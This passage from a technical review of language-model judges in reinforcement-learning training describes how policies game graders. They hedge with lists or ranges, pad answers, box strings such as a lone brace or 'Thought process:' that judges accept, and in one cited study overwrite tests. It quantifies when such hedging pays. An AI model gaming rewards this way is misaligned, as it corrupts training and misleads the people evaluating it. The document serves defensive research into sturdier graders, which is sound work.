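| What is the larger root of x² − 8x + 15 = 0? | 5 | 3 or 5 | Reject |
| Solve x² − 8x + 15 = 0. | 3, 5 | 3 or 5 | Accept |
| How many birds are in the picture? | 7 | from 0 to 10 | Reject |
| For which x is x² ≤ 10x? | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 | from 0 to 10 | Accept |
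| What is the chance of drawing two red balls, without putting the first back? | 3/10 | 3/10 without replacement, 9/25 with it | Reject |
| What is the square root of a², for real a? | the absolute value of a | a if a ≥ 0, otherwise −a | Accept |

An answer should fail if it leaves open something the question required the policy to settle. "3 or 5" solves the equation but doesn't identify the larger root. In the question about the bag, the first ball stays out, so the conditional answer of 9/25 is only a second guess.

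Some correct answers are conditional. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives a group theory problem that asks how many copies of the trivial representation a certain two-dimensional representation contains. The full answer is 2 if the whole representation is trivial and 1 otherwise. Qwen3-235B answered 1, missing the first case. A judge that rejected every conditional answer would mark the full answer wrong.

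An answer of "about 10" is harder to classify when the reference is 10. The policy has given one value, but it would probably have written the same thing if the true count were 9 or 11. One practical solution is to delete "about" and compare the number with the reference, so that the word doesn't affect the grade.

### When listing pays

Suppose the policy's three most likely answers to a question are correct with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If it boxes only the most likely one, it earns an average reward of 0.4. A list of all three contains the correct answer with probability 0.9. If the judge accepts such a list with probability f when it contains the correct answer, the average reward for listing all three is 0.9f, which exceeds 0.4 when f is above about 0.44.

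In general, with candidates in order of probability, a list of k answers pays when

f > p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

This assumes that the judge accepts every correct single answer and rejects every list that lacks the correct answer. If it accepts only 90% of correct single answers, a single answer earns 0.36 and the threshold for the three-item list falls to 0.40. Rejecting correct single answers therefore makes listing more attractive.

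| Probabilities of the three candidates | f needed for a list of two | f needed for a list of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Listing several candidates raises expected reward most easily on questions where the policy is least reliable, and GRPO gives a lone success on those questions its largest advantage. A range can do even better than a list. If "from 0 to 10" is certain to contain the count, the judge's acceptance rate for the range only has to exceed p₁. On a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time, the range is the better choice if the judge accepts it slightly more than 10% of the time. A judge may accept ranges less often than lists, though, because the reference answer doesn't appear in them word for word.

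No published test seems to report f, and the patterns Lyu and colleagues audited don't include lists of candidates. One verifier in the survey by Gupta and Joshi accepted a third of ordinary wrong answers. A list that includes the correct answer is probably harder to reject, so an f above 0.44 is quite possible for a judge of that quality.

Developers can measure f before training with little compute. They can take questions on which the policy's eight responses disagree, combine the correct answer with two of the policy's wrong answers in random order, and count how often the judge accepts the result. The same eight responses give a rough estimate of the probabilities in the formula.

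With partial credit, f is the average credit given to a list that contains the correct answer. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a project on search agents (models that look things up before answering), a judge scores final answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the judge gave half credit to a list containing the correct answer, listing three candidates in the example above would earn 0.45 on average, compared with 0.4 for a single answer. Any score above zero also makes the agent eligible for a bonus for searching more.

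### Training runs with vague or padded answers

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University found the clearest case of hedging while developing models that read images as well as text. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot runs with a carelessly designed verifier. After more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language models used as graders gave such answers high rewards.

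The counting answer is true for any count up to 10, so the policy could give it without using the picture. It also contains the word "correct", which may have influenced the judge as much as the range did. The relativity answer is harder to fault because it may well have been true, and a judge comparing meanings could reasonably match it to a reference such as 0.99 times the speed of light. But it would fit almost any other very high speed just as well.

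Extraction would not have stopped either answer, because both phrases are short and would pass through a strict extraction program unchanged. In the finished reward system, the policy marks its final answer with special box tokens, and the grader compares only the boxed content with the reference. The developers had found that extraction by a language model was often inaccurate on varied questions. They don't specify which extraction method the pilot runs used, which model was the judge, or how often the judge accepted the vague answers.

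The finished system checks numerical maths answers with SymPy, allowing a small tolerance. This check would reject both phrases when the reference is a number. For general questions about images, the system also tries SymPy first, but it sends any answer that doesn't match to a judge, so a vague count could still reach a language model.

One weak verifier can also damage training on other subjects. In another of the team's runs, science and maths questions had a well-tuned verifier, but some other image questions did not. The policy learned to exploit the verifier for questions with several images. After step 150, the reward on science and maths stopped rising, and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply.

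### Search agents and word-matching rewards

Search agents have learned to write longer answers to include the right one, mostly when a program grades them by matching words. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports this in early experiments with a reward it calls exact match. A strict exact match would not reward a long answer that merely contains the reference, so the program presumably searched for the reference inside the answer. The developers replaced that reward with an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference.

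F1 reduces the reward for listing several candidates but doesn't always remove the incentive. If every candidate is one word and the policy separates them with commas, a list containing the correct answer scores 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67, with two candidates and 0.5 with three. With the earlier probabilities, listing two candidates earns an average of 0.47, which is still better than giving only one.

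*MaskSearch* (2025) compared three rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent, each computed on the final answer extracted from the response. The first was token-level recall, the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the answer. With this reward, the agent padded its answers with irrelevant information. Adding a length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the agent began to list candidate answers within the limit.

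With the published settings, the length penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference, so an agent can list eight candidates, each as long as the reference, without being penalized. The penalty is 0.2 at 16 times the reference length and reaches its maximum of 0.8 at 128 times.

The table shows these rewards for the example with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and adds a judge that accepts half of all lists containing the correct answer.

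| Reward | One candidate | Two candidates | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, with or without the length penalty | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Judge with f = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Judge with f = 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The third reward in *MaskSearch* was a 0 or 1 from Qwen2.5-72B, which compared the extracted answer with the reference. It beat the two recall rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points, and *MaskSearch* used it for the main training. This is good evidence that a judge can grade better than a word count, but weaker evidence that the judge was safe from exploitation, because a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored the comparison. If the policy had learned answers that the judge wrongly accepts, the evaluation could have counted them as successes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the meaningless strings.

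Policies have also offered judges several options. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes a policy that used parentheses to fit several possible lines of dialogue into one reply, but doesn't report how often this happened or how much reward these replies earned.

### Grading instructions for extra names and ranges

A judge is less likely to accept a list of candidate answers if its instructions cover such lists. OpenAI's SimpleQA template, which Mao and colleagues published in full, covers them. It has three grades and includes examples about the names of Barack Obama's children and a paper's citation count.

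| Reference | Answer, shortened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha | Malia, Sasha, and Susan | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha | Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha | Malia | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha | Probably Malia and Sasha, but I would have to check | Correct |
| Malia and Sasha | One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
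| 120k | 115k | Correct |
| 120k | 113k | Incorrect |
| 120k | Around 100k | Not attempted |
| 120k | More than 50k | Not attempted |

Under the template, an answer worded as a guess still gets full credit if it contains the complete reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, but a list of alternative answers does not. A range is graded "not attempted" because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference number. In Mao and colleagues' training, only "correct" earned a reward of 1, so a policy gained nothing from a range or a list if the judge followed the template.

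Judges don't always follow the template. To find responses that this kind of grading handles inconsistently, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had the judge grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades differed most. Several of the patterns they found were hedges or approximations, for which the template has special rules. In one example, the reference was 200 stars classified per hour, and the answer was three per minute, or 180 per hour. In another, the question asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, and the model replied only that it was a very long time.

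Some newer judge prompts for search agents have no rule for a prediction that contains several candidates. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the judge receives a list of accepted answers and checks whether the prediction means the same as at least one of them. The evaluation prompt in *ARBOR* (2026) similarly counts a match with any one option in the reference as correct. This makes sense when the options are different names for the same person or place, but a judge could mistakenly apply "any one" to the prediction too, and accept it because one of its candidates matches.

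### Sub-answers that belong together

Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam have several parts, so Zhai and colleagues told the models to number their sub-answers and put them all in one box. Another model, which was told to separate multiple answers with commas, extracted the contents. A judge then compared the result with the reference, taking the order of the parts into account.

No policy was learning from the verdicts in the audit. In training, an extracting model that separates answers with commas could hide whether they are parts of one answer or alternative guesses. If a policy boxes "3 or 5" for a question with one answer, the extracting model may return "3, 5". It may return the same text for a two-part question answered with "(1) 3, (2) 5". A program that copies the box unchanged would preserve the "or" and the numbering, which the judge needs to tell the two cases apart.

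Developers also have to decide whether to give partial credit for multi-part answers. With all-or-nothing grading, a policy that gets each of four independent parts right 80% of the time earns a reward on only 41% of attempts. Credit for each part would give it more to learn from, but without a deduction for wrong extras, a policy could list many candidates and get credit for any that were correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* leaves out questions with several sub-questions, partly because a response that gets only some of them right is harder to grade. Its training set still includes single questions whose answer is a set or an interval.

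### Remedies and the correct answers they reject

The simplest remedy is to tell the policy to box a single final answer and have a program reject any field that contains "or" or a comma. This blocks ordinary lists, but it also blocks valid answers such as "x < 1 or x > 3", the point (3, 5), and 1,200. It also accepts ±2, which stands for two candidates.

A less strict version keeps only the first candidate. A list then earns no more reward than its first entry would alone, so the policy gains nothing by listing several answers. However, this rule drops everything after the first value in a multi-part answer, and it extracts 3 from a phrase such as "not 3 but 5".

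An extracting model that must return one value without seeing the reference, like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, can also reduce a hedged answer such as "3 or 5" to a single number. It can choose the correct number only by luck or by working out the answer itself.

A better option for mixed datasets is to match the number of answers to the number in the reference. If the reference has two roots, the policy may give two values, and a third causes a rejection. The check must be able to reject an answer without the judge reconsidering it. *SearchArt* includes set equality among its rules, but an answer that fails because of an extra item can still go to the judge, which may accept it.

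Counting also goes wrong when equivalent answers have different numbers of items. A program may count ±2 as one item and "2, −2" as two. A policy may write a repeated root once while the reference lists it twice. References can contain more than the question asks for. In one SimpleQA example, the reference gives a season, an episode number and a title. The template accepts either the numbers or the title alone, but a strict count would reject both.

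Counting the items in an answer helps catch omissions, which judges can miss. *TinyV* (2025) used two language models to find correct answers among those that a rule-based checker had rejected. In a check of the two models' judgments, 99.5% were accurate, and the only mistake was accepting a response with a missing component. But counting doesn't catch ranges, since "from 0 to 10" is a single item. To reject those, the program also has to check the answer's type, requiring a number when the reference is a number.

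A contradiction rule, like the one in the SimpleQA template, leaves the decision to the judge. It can handle answers in prose, where a program can't easily count candidates. Its false negatives come from harmless extra material. A policy might box "x = 3, since x = −3 is not a length", and the judge could treat −3 as a second candidate. Haas and colleagues found inconsistent grades even for a response that correctly named a governor of Assam and then added the dates of his term.

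Developers can also rewrite the question so that only one form of answer fits. One question in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* ends by asking for "a single inequality", which rules out a list of possible bounds. However, a policy may then derive the right bounds but lose the reward for writing them as two inequalities.

For numerical questions, Haas and colleagues added the acceptable range to the reference answer. The longitude of Lilongwe, for example, is listed as 33.7738, and the judge may accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. After this change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4, which suggests that the old rule had rejected some acceptable answers. In training, the judge should also require a single number inside the range, because otherwise the policy could answer with a range.

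Multiple-choice questions need a different kind of rewriting, because a policy can earn reward by guessing a letter. The GLM team turned such questions into fill-in-the-blank ones to remove this source of noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does so only when a model judges that the question still makes sense without its options and has a unique answer. Roughly seven in ten multiple-choice questions could be converted, which lowered their share in three training sets from 31.8% to 8.8%, from 22.1% to 6.5% and from 48.4% to 13.2%.

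Removing the answer options makes questions harder. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that without them, on maths and engineering questions from one benchmark, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.10 to 62.90 and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.33 to 55.58. A lower chance of being right usually lowers the f at which listing several answers becomes worthwhile, so a developer who removes the options should add a rule against lists at the same time.

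A developer could also accept lists but reduce the reward for each extra candidate. *WebSeer* (2025) does something similar for a search agent that can submit answers repeatedly, multiplying its score by a discount factor for every submission. Suppose a list that contains the correct answer earns 1 with one candidate, 0.5 with two and 0.25 with three. In the running example, two candidates then earn an average of 0.35 and three earn 0.225, both less than the 0.4 for a single answer. If each extra candidate halves the reward, listing never raises the average reward, because no extra candidate is likelier to be right than the first.

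On hard questions, GRPO weakens this protection, just as it weakens a small deduction for length, because the only successful response in a group gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.25 or 1. When the reference is a single value, giving lists zero reward is safer, even if the policy occasionally gets nothing for a correct answer because it added an unnecessary alternative.

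## Which weakness the policy finds first

A list of a judge's flaws doesn't tell a developer which ones a policy will exploit. Training can only reinforce text that the policy has written and the judge has accepted. A judge may accept a lone brace, a boast and a list of three candidates, but if the policy never boxes any of these, training can't reinforce them.

### Exposure

Exposure is how often the policy produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues also multiply by the number of responses in a training step, which gives the average number of rewards for that pattern per step. Each step in their runs uses 32 questions with eight responses each, or 256 responses.

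| Share of responses with the pattern | Share of these that the judge accepts | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 4% | 1% | 0.1 |

At the start, the pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about nine times as many rewards as the one it accepts 90% of the time. Each reward makes the 60% pattern a little more common, so its lead tends to grow. Someone who tested only the judge would worry most about the 90% pattern.

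### Fourteen planted patterns, seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 300 steps on maths questions with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a rule-based checker separately recorded which answers were correct. The 14 patterns were the 13 kinds of adversarial text from Huang and colleagues' test plus the opener "Thought process:" from Zhao and colleagues.

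The original policy wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This made how often the policy wrote a pattern independent of how readily a judge accepted it.

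Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four judges on both a hard and an easy set of questions, nine used three other judges on hard questions only, and three were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test outputs that both used it and fooled the judge was up by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table compares how well four measurements, all made before training, predicted this. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

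| Measurement | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top, out of 12 | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Testing the judge alone still predicts fairly well which patterns are dangerous (0.937). Exposure mainly helps predict which one the policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the pattern it exploited first was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often.

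The 12 runs are not fully independent because they start from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each from its own version, with only two patterns planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. Predictions based on the false positive rate were wrong in four runs, and those based on the policy's own habits were wrong in the other two.

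Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the pattern's rewards per step. By this rule, exploitation begins around step 45 for a pattern that earns 6.1 rewards per step, and would take about 400 steps for one that earns 0.7, longer than the runs lasted. In all six extra runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step.

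In Huang and colleagues' tests, the original DeepSeek judge accepted many non-answers, yet their policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. They suggested that the policy was too weak to exploit the original. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges on hard questions, the fine-tuned judge failed in all three runs. The original failed in one, which was also the only one where any pattern's exposure passed 1.92. These results suggest that Huang and colleagues' policy may instead have produced too few of the strings that the original judge accepts.

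### Why exploitation happened only on hard questions

Exploitation occurred only on the hard set, which contained questions that the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On the easy set, where it had solved each question in five to seven of eight attempts, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the planted patterns 14.7% of the time on both sets.

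What differed was the competition. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard questions and 61% to 67% on easy ones. Since GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses:

expected advantage ≈ (a − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Here a is the acceptance rate for the pattern and q is the rate for all responses. If a is 0.60, the advantage is about +0.96 on hard questions (q = 0.21), which strongly reinforces the non-answer, and −0.08 on easy ones (q = 0.64), which slightly discourages it. Multiplying this advantage by how often the policy writes the pattern predicted exploitation at 0.993, a little better than exposure did. The hard and easy questions also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

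Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow writing instructions, with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses by step 38 when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, and by step 47 when the task was trivially easy. In two versions of moderate difficulty, this took 58 and 77 steps. The bonus was added to the task reward, so responses that all succeeded at the task could still earn different rewards. By contrast, a non-answer has to replace the answer, and it can't earn more than a correct answer from a judge that gives only 0 or 1.

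### Blocking patterns one at a time

A developer who finds that a judge accepts some string may add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked this way, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four.

Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change the outcome, because the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original runs and exploited that one again. The other two runs blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy soon exploited another.

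Exposure predicted the replacement in one of those two runs. In the other, it predicted a fake system message, which never spread. The judge accepted that message only 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for all responses. The replacement was a boast with the third-highest exposure. Before choosing what to block, a developer should therefore compare a pattern's acceptance rate with the rate for ordinary responses.

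One exploit can also replace another without a rule blocking the first. In two of the extra runs, the policy began exploiting `{` at step 40 and had switched to "Thought process:" by step 300. The judge accepted the brace on 69% of questions and the phrase on 86%. Once most responses in a group were braces, only a response the judge accepted more often could become more common. A monitor that searched only for braces would have wrongly shown the problem going away.

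### How the patterns got past extraction

All these runs used answer extraction, but the planted strings contained no boxed answer, so the extractor fell back to sending the judge the last 1,000 characters of the response, which included the strings.

If responses without a boxed answer had been given zero reward, none of the 14 patterns, as they were planted, would have received any. The penalty that Ma and colleagues apply when extraction fails would also have discouraged the policy from writing these patterns.

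Extracting the final answer first would have lost few of this policy's correct answers. The separate checker read only boxed answers, and a hand check of 200 responses found five mistakes, all correct answers without a box. The error rate was 0.3% after the sample was weighted to represent all responses. A policy that hasn't learned the format would lose far more correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on this kind of training, lists the extraction program and the format reward among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

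If responses without a box had received zero reward, the policy would have had to start putting the strings that fool the judge in boxes, but the judge would have been just as vulnerable to them.

Nobody has measured how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues detected the patterns with programs that treat any response with a non-empty box as an ordinary attempt, so their study could not have recorded an exploit inside the box. The study is strong evidence against permissive fallbacks, but it doesn't measure how safe a judge is under strict extraction.

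### Two judges from 2026

Lyu and colleagues also tested two recent judges with the same 14 strings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of questions, but its next-highest rate was only 3.2%, for "Thought process:". Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the strings, "Thought process:" on 1.5% of questions and "True" on even fewer.

Qwen3.8-27B sometimes accepts two strings, and the policy used in the study wrote each of them in at most 4.4% of its responses to hard questions. In training, they would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per step, too few to make a run worthwhile, so no one has yet tested whether a policy in training can exploit this judge.

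Extracting answers by counting braces should remove the Qwen3.6-35B judge's weakness to a lone brace, but the policy could still box a literal `\{`, which the audit didn't include. The audit ran this judge with its reasoning turned off, and the results might differ with it on.

### What planting leaves unanswered

In the three control runs, where nothing was planted, the policy exploited no pattern. It wrote the patterns so rarely that they would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted all of them. The experiments therefore show which of the available weaknesses a policy exploits first, but they don't show that a policy this small would find any of them on its own.

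Huang and colleagues' policy did find the brace on its own, but its run was longer and used 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' runs. If that policy wrote the 14 patterns as rarely as the small one did, about one would still appear in every step. Each response counts for less in such a large batch, so the threshold of 1.92, which is 0.75% of the responses in Lyu and colleagues' runs, should not be carried over as a raw number.

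Even that share isn't a safe limit for other setups. When Prime Intellect gave a bonus for the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of stories containing it rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 100 times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and every story containing the word received the bonus. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any pattern, however rare, although rare ones take longer.

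Exposure is also more useful for ranking patterns within one run than for comparing runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs in which the policy could overwrite the tests or write code that fitted only the visible examples. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach cheating in half of its responses. Cheating became dominant sooner when the policy generated more responses per question, and also when easy questions came first.

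Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted with an error of 11.3% the typical step at which cheating took over in a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator needs examples of cheating to learn from, so it can't help with an exploit nobody has seen yet. Lyu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it covers only 14 known patterns and a larger policy might find others.

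### Testing a grader before training

Exposure can be turned into a check that a developer runs before training:

1. Sample a few thousand responses from the starting policy, mostly on hard questions.
2. Send the complete responses through the same extraction program, judge prompt and settings that training will use.
3. Read the responses that the judge accepts and a strict rule-based checker rejects, and separate equivalent answers, such as 45° for π/4, from false positives.
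4. Take each false positive, along with strings from published tests, and measure how often the judge accepts it across several hundred questions, both inside a box and without one.
5. Multiply by how often the policy writes the pattern, and compare the judge's acceptance rate with its rate for ordinary responses.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each policy version and question set, about 5% of the number in one training run. A pattern absent from all 4,000 probably makes up less than 0.075% of responses and earns fewer than 0.2 rewards per step. Their timing rule would then put exploitation at around step 1,400 or later, but this extrapolates far beyond the runs the rule is based on. The check is worth repeating on later checkpoints, because the policy's responses change during training and one exploit can replace another.

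Estimating rarer patterns is difficult. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tunes a copy of the policy on exploits and uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original policy to produce them. Its estimates early in training were still too low by orders of magnitude.

Published lists can't contain every string worth testing in step 4, so a developer may want to generate more. One way is fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. Ray altered answers to arithmetic questions, for example by removing the final-answer marker or adding a contradictory result, and gave them to a faulty checker and a strict one. Any answer that only the faulty checker accepted pointed to a possible flaw. These made up 51.3% of one set of altered maths answers, and when the fuzzer altered them again, the faulty checker accepted all of the new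 versions too.

A random search over prepared answers found a flaw within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. A simple learning algorithm reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. But Ray chose the answers available to the algorithm and did not train a language model. A developer still has to sample the policy to find out what it writes, because fuzzing only measures what a grader accepts.

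In one of Ray's results, a tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An extraction program that rejects everything would also have a false positive rate of zero, so a test of the program should count how many correct answers it accepts as well.

Experiments with random grading errors are a poor guide to this danger. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* redrew its added errors at random each time, so the policy could not learn to trigger them.

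The same study also trained a policy with a real 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge's rewards kept rising while the policy's true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. When the real tests set the reward, the true score peaked at 0.900. The judge accepted more than 90% of correct responses throughout, so high recall did not prevent the decline.

*Rate or Fate?* recommends measuring J, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, early in training. This measurement is useful only if the wrong answers include the kind the policy will learn to write. On the small policy's ordinary answers, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge had a J of about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard questions.

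## What is lost when the judge cannot see the reasoning

Extraction hides persuasive text from the judge but also removes text that is useful for grading. A correct answer can depend on a unit or definition that appears only in the working. A correct answer can also come from a faulty method, which the judge cannot detect from the answer alone. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no short answer to extract.

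### Less accurate grading

Li and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with VerifyBench, whose 3,989 questions come from university courses and academic competitions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each question, and experts labelled whether each response matched the reference answer. Every judge received the question, the reference answer, and either the full response or only the boxed answer. Judges could write at most 8 tokens in some tests and about 4,000 in others.

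The table gives the accuracy (%) of xVerify-9B-C, a specialised judge with 9 billion parameters, when it could write only 8 tokens.

| Subject | Full response | Boxed answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 96.28 | 96.48 |
| Biology | 89.96 | 89.16 |
| Physics | 93.78 | 91.78 |
| All subjects, including maths | 90.96 | 89.07 |

The overall difference of 1.89 points amounts to about 75 more mistakes on 3,989 questions. Most of the loss seems to be in maths, where the overall scores imply a fall from 83.0% to about 79%. Chemistry shows no loss, perhaps because a formula or compound name usually makes sense by itself.

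Missing units are one likely cause of such mistakes. Suppose the reference is 250 g, and the policy works in kilograms and boxes 0.25. The full response shows that this is the same mass, but a judge that sees only 0.25 has to guess the unit.

Variables defined in the reasoning cause a similar problem. If a question asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides a, b and c, the policy might define s as half the perimeter and box 2s. The answer is correct, but the judge cannot see the definition of s. Strict extraction also misses correct answers that the policy did not box.

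Training should make all three mistakes rarer. A developer can instruct the policy to include units in the box and to use only the question's variables, and the policy then loses reward whenever it doesn't. The responses in VerifyBench were fixed, so they could not improve in this way.

The comparison also favours full responses in two ways. All the judges used the xVerify prompt, which Chen and colleagues wrote for full responses. The experts considered the reasoning when deciding whether a boxed answer matched the reference, so some labels may depend on text that a judge given only the boxed answer could not see.

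General chat models gained more from the extra text. Li and colleagues found that these models did poorly when they saw only boxed answers and had to reply briefly, and much better when they saw full responses and could reply at length. Part of that gain came from the longer replies rather than the extra context. The Qwen3 models reason before giving a verdict, so they produced no valid verdicts on full responses when limited to 8 tokens. With a higher limit, Qwen3-14B scored 91.11% on full responses, slightly above xVerify-9B-C's 90.86% in the same setting.

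It would help to know how many of the extra mistakes are rejections of correct answers, since these usually slow training down, while wrongly accepted answers can derail it. But the published recall figures are inconsistent. When grading full responses in maths, Qwen2.5-7B has almost the same accuracy with short and long replies (78.18% and 77.88%), yet its recall is 91.99% in one case and 47.51% in the other. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify judges also swap between the two settings in every subject. These look like reporting errors, so the accuracy figures are probably safer to use.

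Li and colleagues conclude that judges should eventually work without extraction. An extraction program is one more thing to build and maintain, and its mistakes carry over into the grade. Specially trained judges can already find the final answer in a long, messy response, and more training on varied answer formats could improve them.

This is a good argument for grading finished models. It is weaker for training, because two points of accuracy matter little if the policy can find a phrase that the judge accepts on most questions. QwQ-32B had not been trained on any of these judges' verdicts, so it had not been rewarded for writing text that fools them. Lyu and colleagues did train policies against their judges, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether a policy would exploit it.

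### Right answers from wrong methods

On the question about the bag with three red balls and two blue ones, a policy might reason that there are ten possible pairs of balls and three red balls, so the chance of drawing two reds is 3/10. The policy should have counted pairs of red balls, but the answer is still right because there are also three of those. With four red balls and two blue ones, the same method gives 4/15 instead of 6/15.

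If a faulty argument reaches the correct answer, 3/10, a judge that sees only the answer accepts it, and GRPO then reinforces the argument as strongly as a sound one. Showing the judge the full response would not necessarily help, since prompts like CompassVerifier's tell it to ignore errors in the reasoning. But a developer who extracts the answer can't ask the same judge to check the reasoning.

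*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens with recent models. The study looked for solutions in which a model guesses, searches through candidates or extrapolates from a few cases at the step the problem is meant to test. Using a different method from the reference solution doesn't count, and neither does trying every case if the model shows that it has covered them all.

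The dataset contains 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The detector was a panel of three language models that voted on each solution without seeing the reference answer, and no model voted on its own solutions. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | Answers accepted as correct (%) | Share of accepted answers that the panel flagged (%) |
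|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 |

Shortcuts were far more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, including solutions with wrong final answers.

When experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, the panel that produced these rates agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions that they considered sound. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts overall. This is doubtful for the lower rates, because a panel with these error rates would report too many shortcuts whenever the true share was below about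 30%. The panel's low rate on easy problems suggests that it wrongly flags fewer solutions there, but the 8.2% for Gemini could still be too high.

What counts as a wrong method is also debatable. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. The matching product proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorization. Ren and colleagues call the method a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory, but a developer who wants a model that solves problems might be happy to reward it.

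Choosing questions with short answers may encourage guessing. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 16% for PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also very hard. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the symbolic formulas common in PHYBench, though they don't claim to have shown this. Whole numbers are also among the easiest answers to extract and grade, so developers have a practical reason to prefer them.

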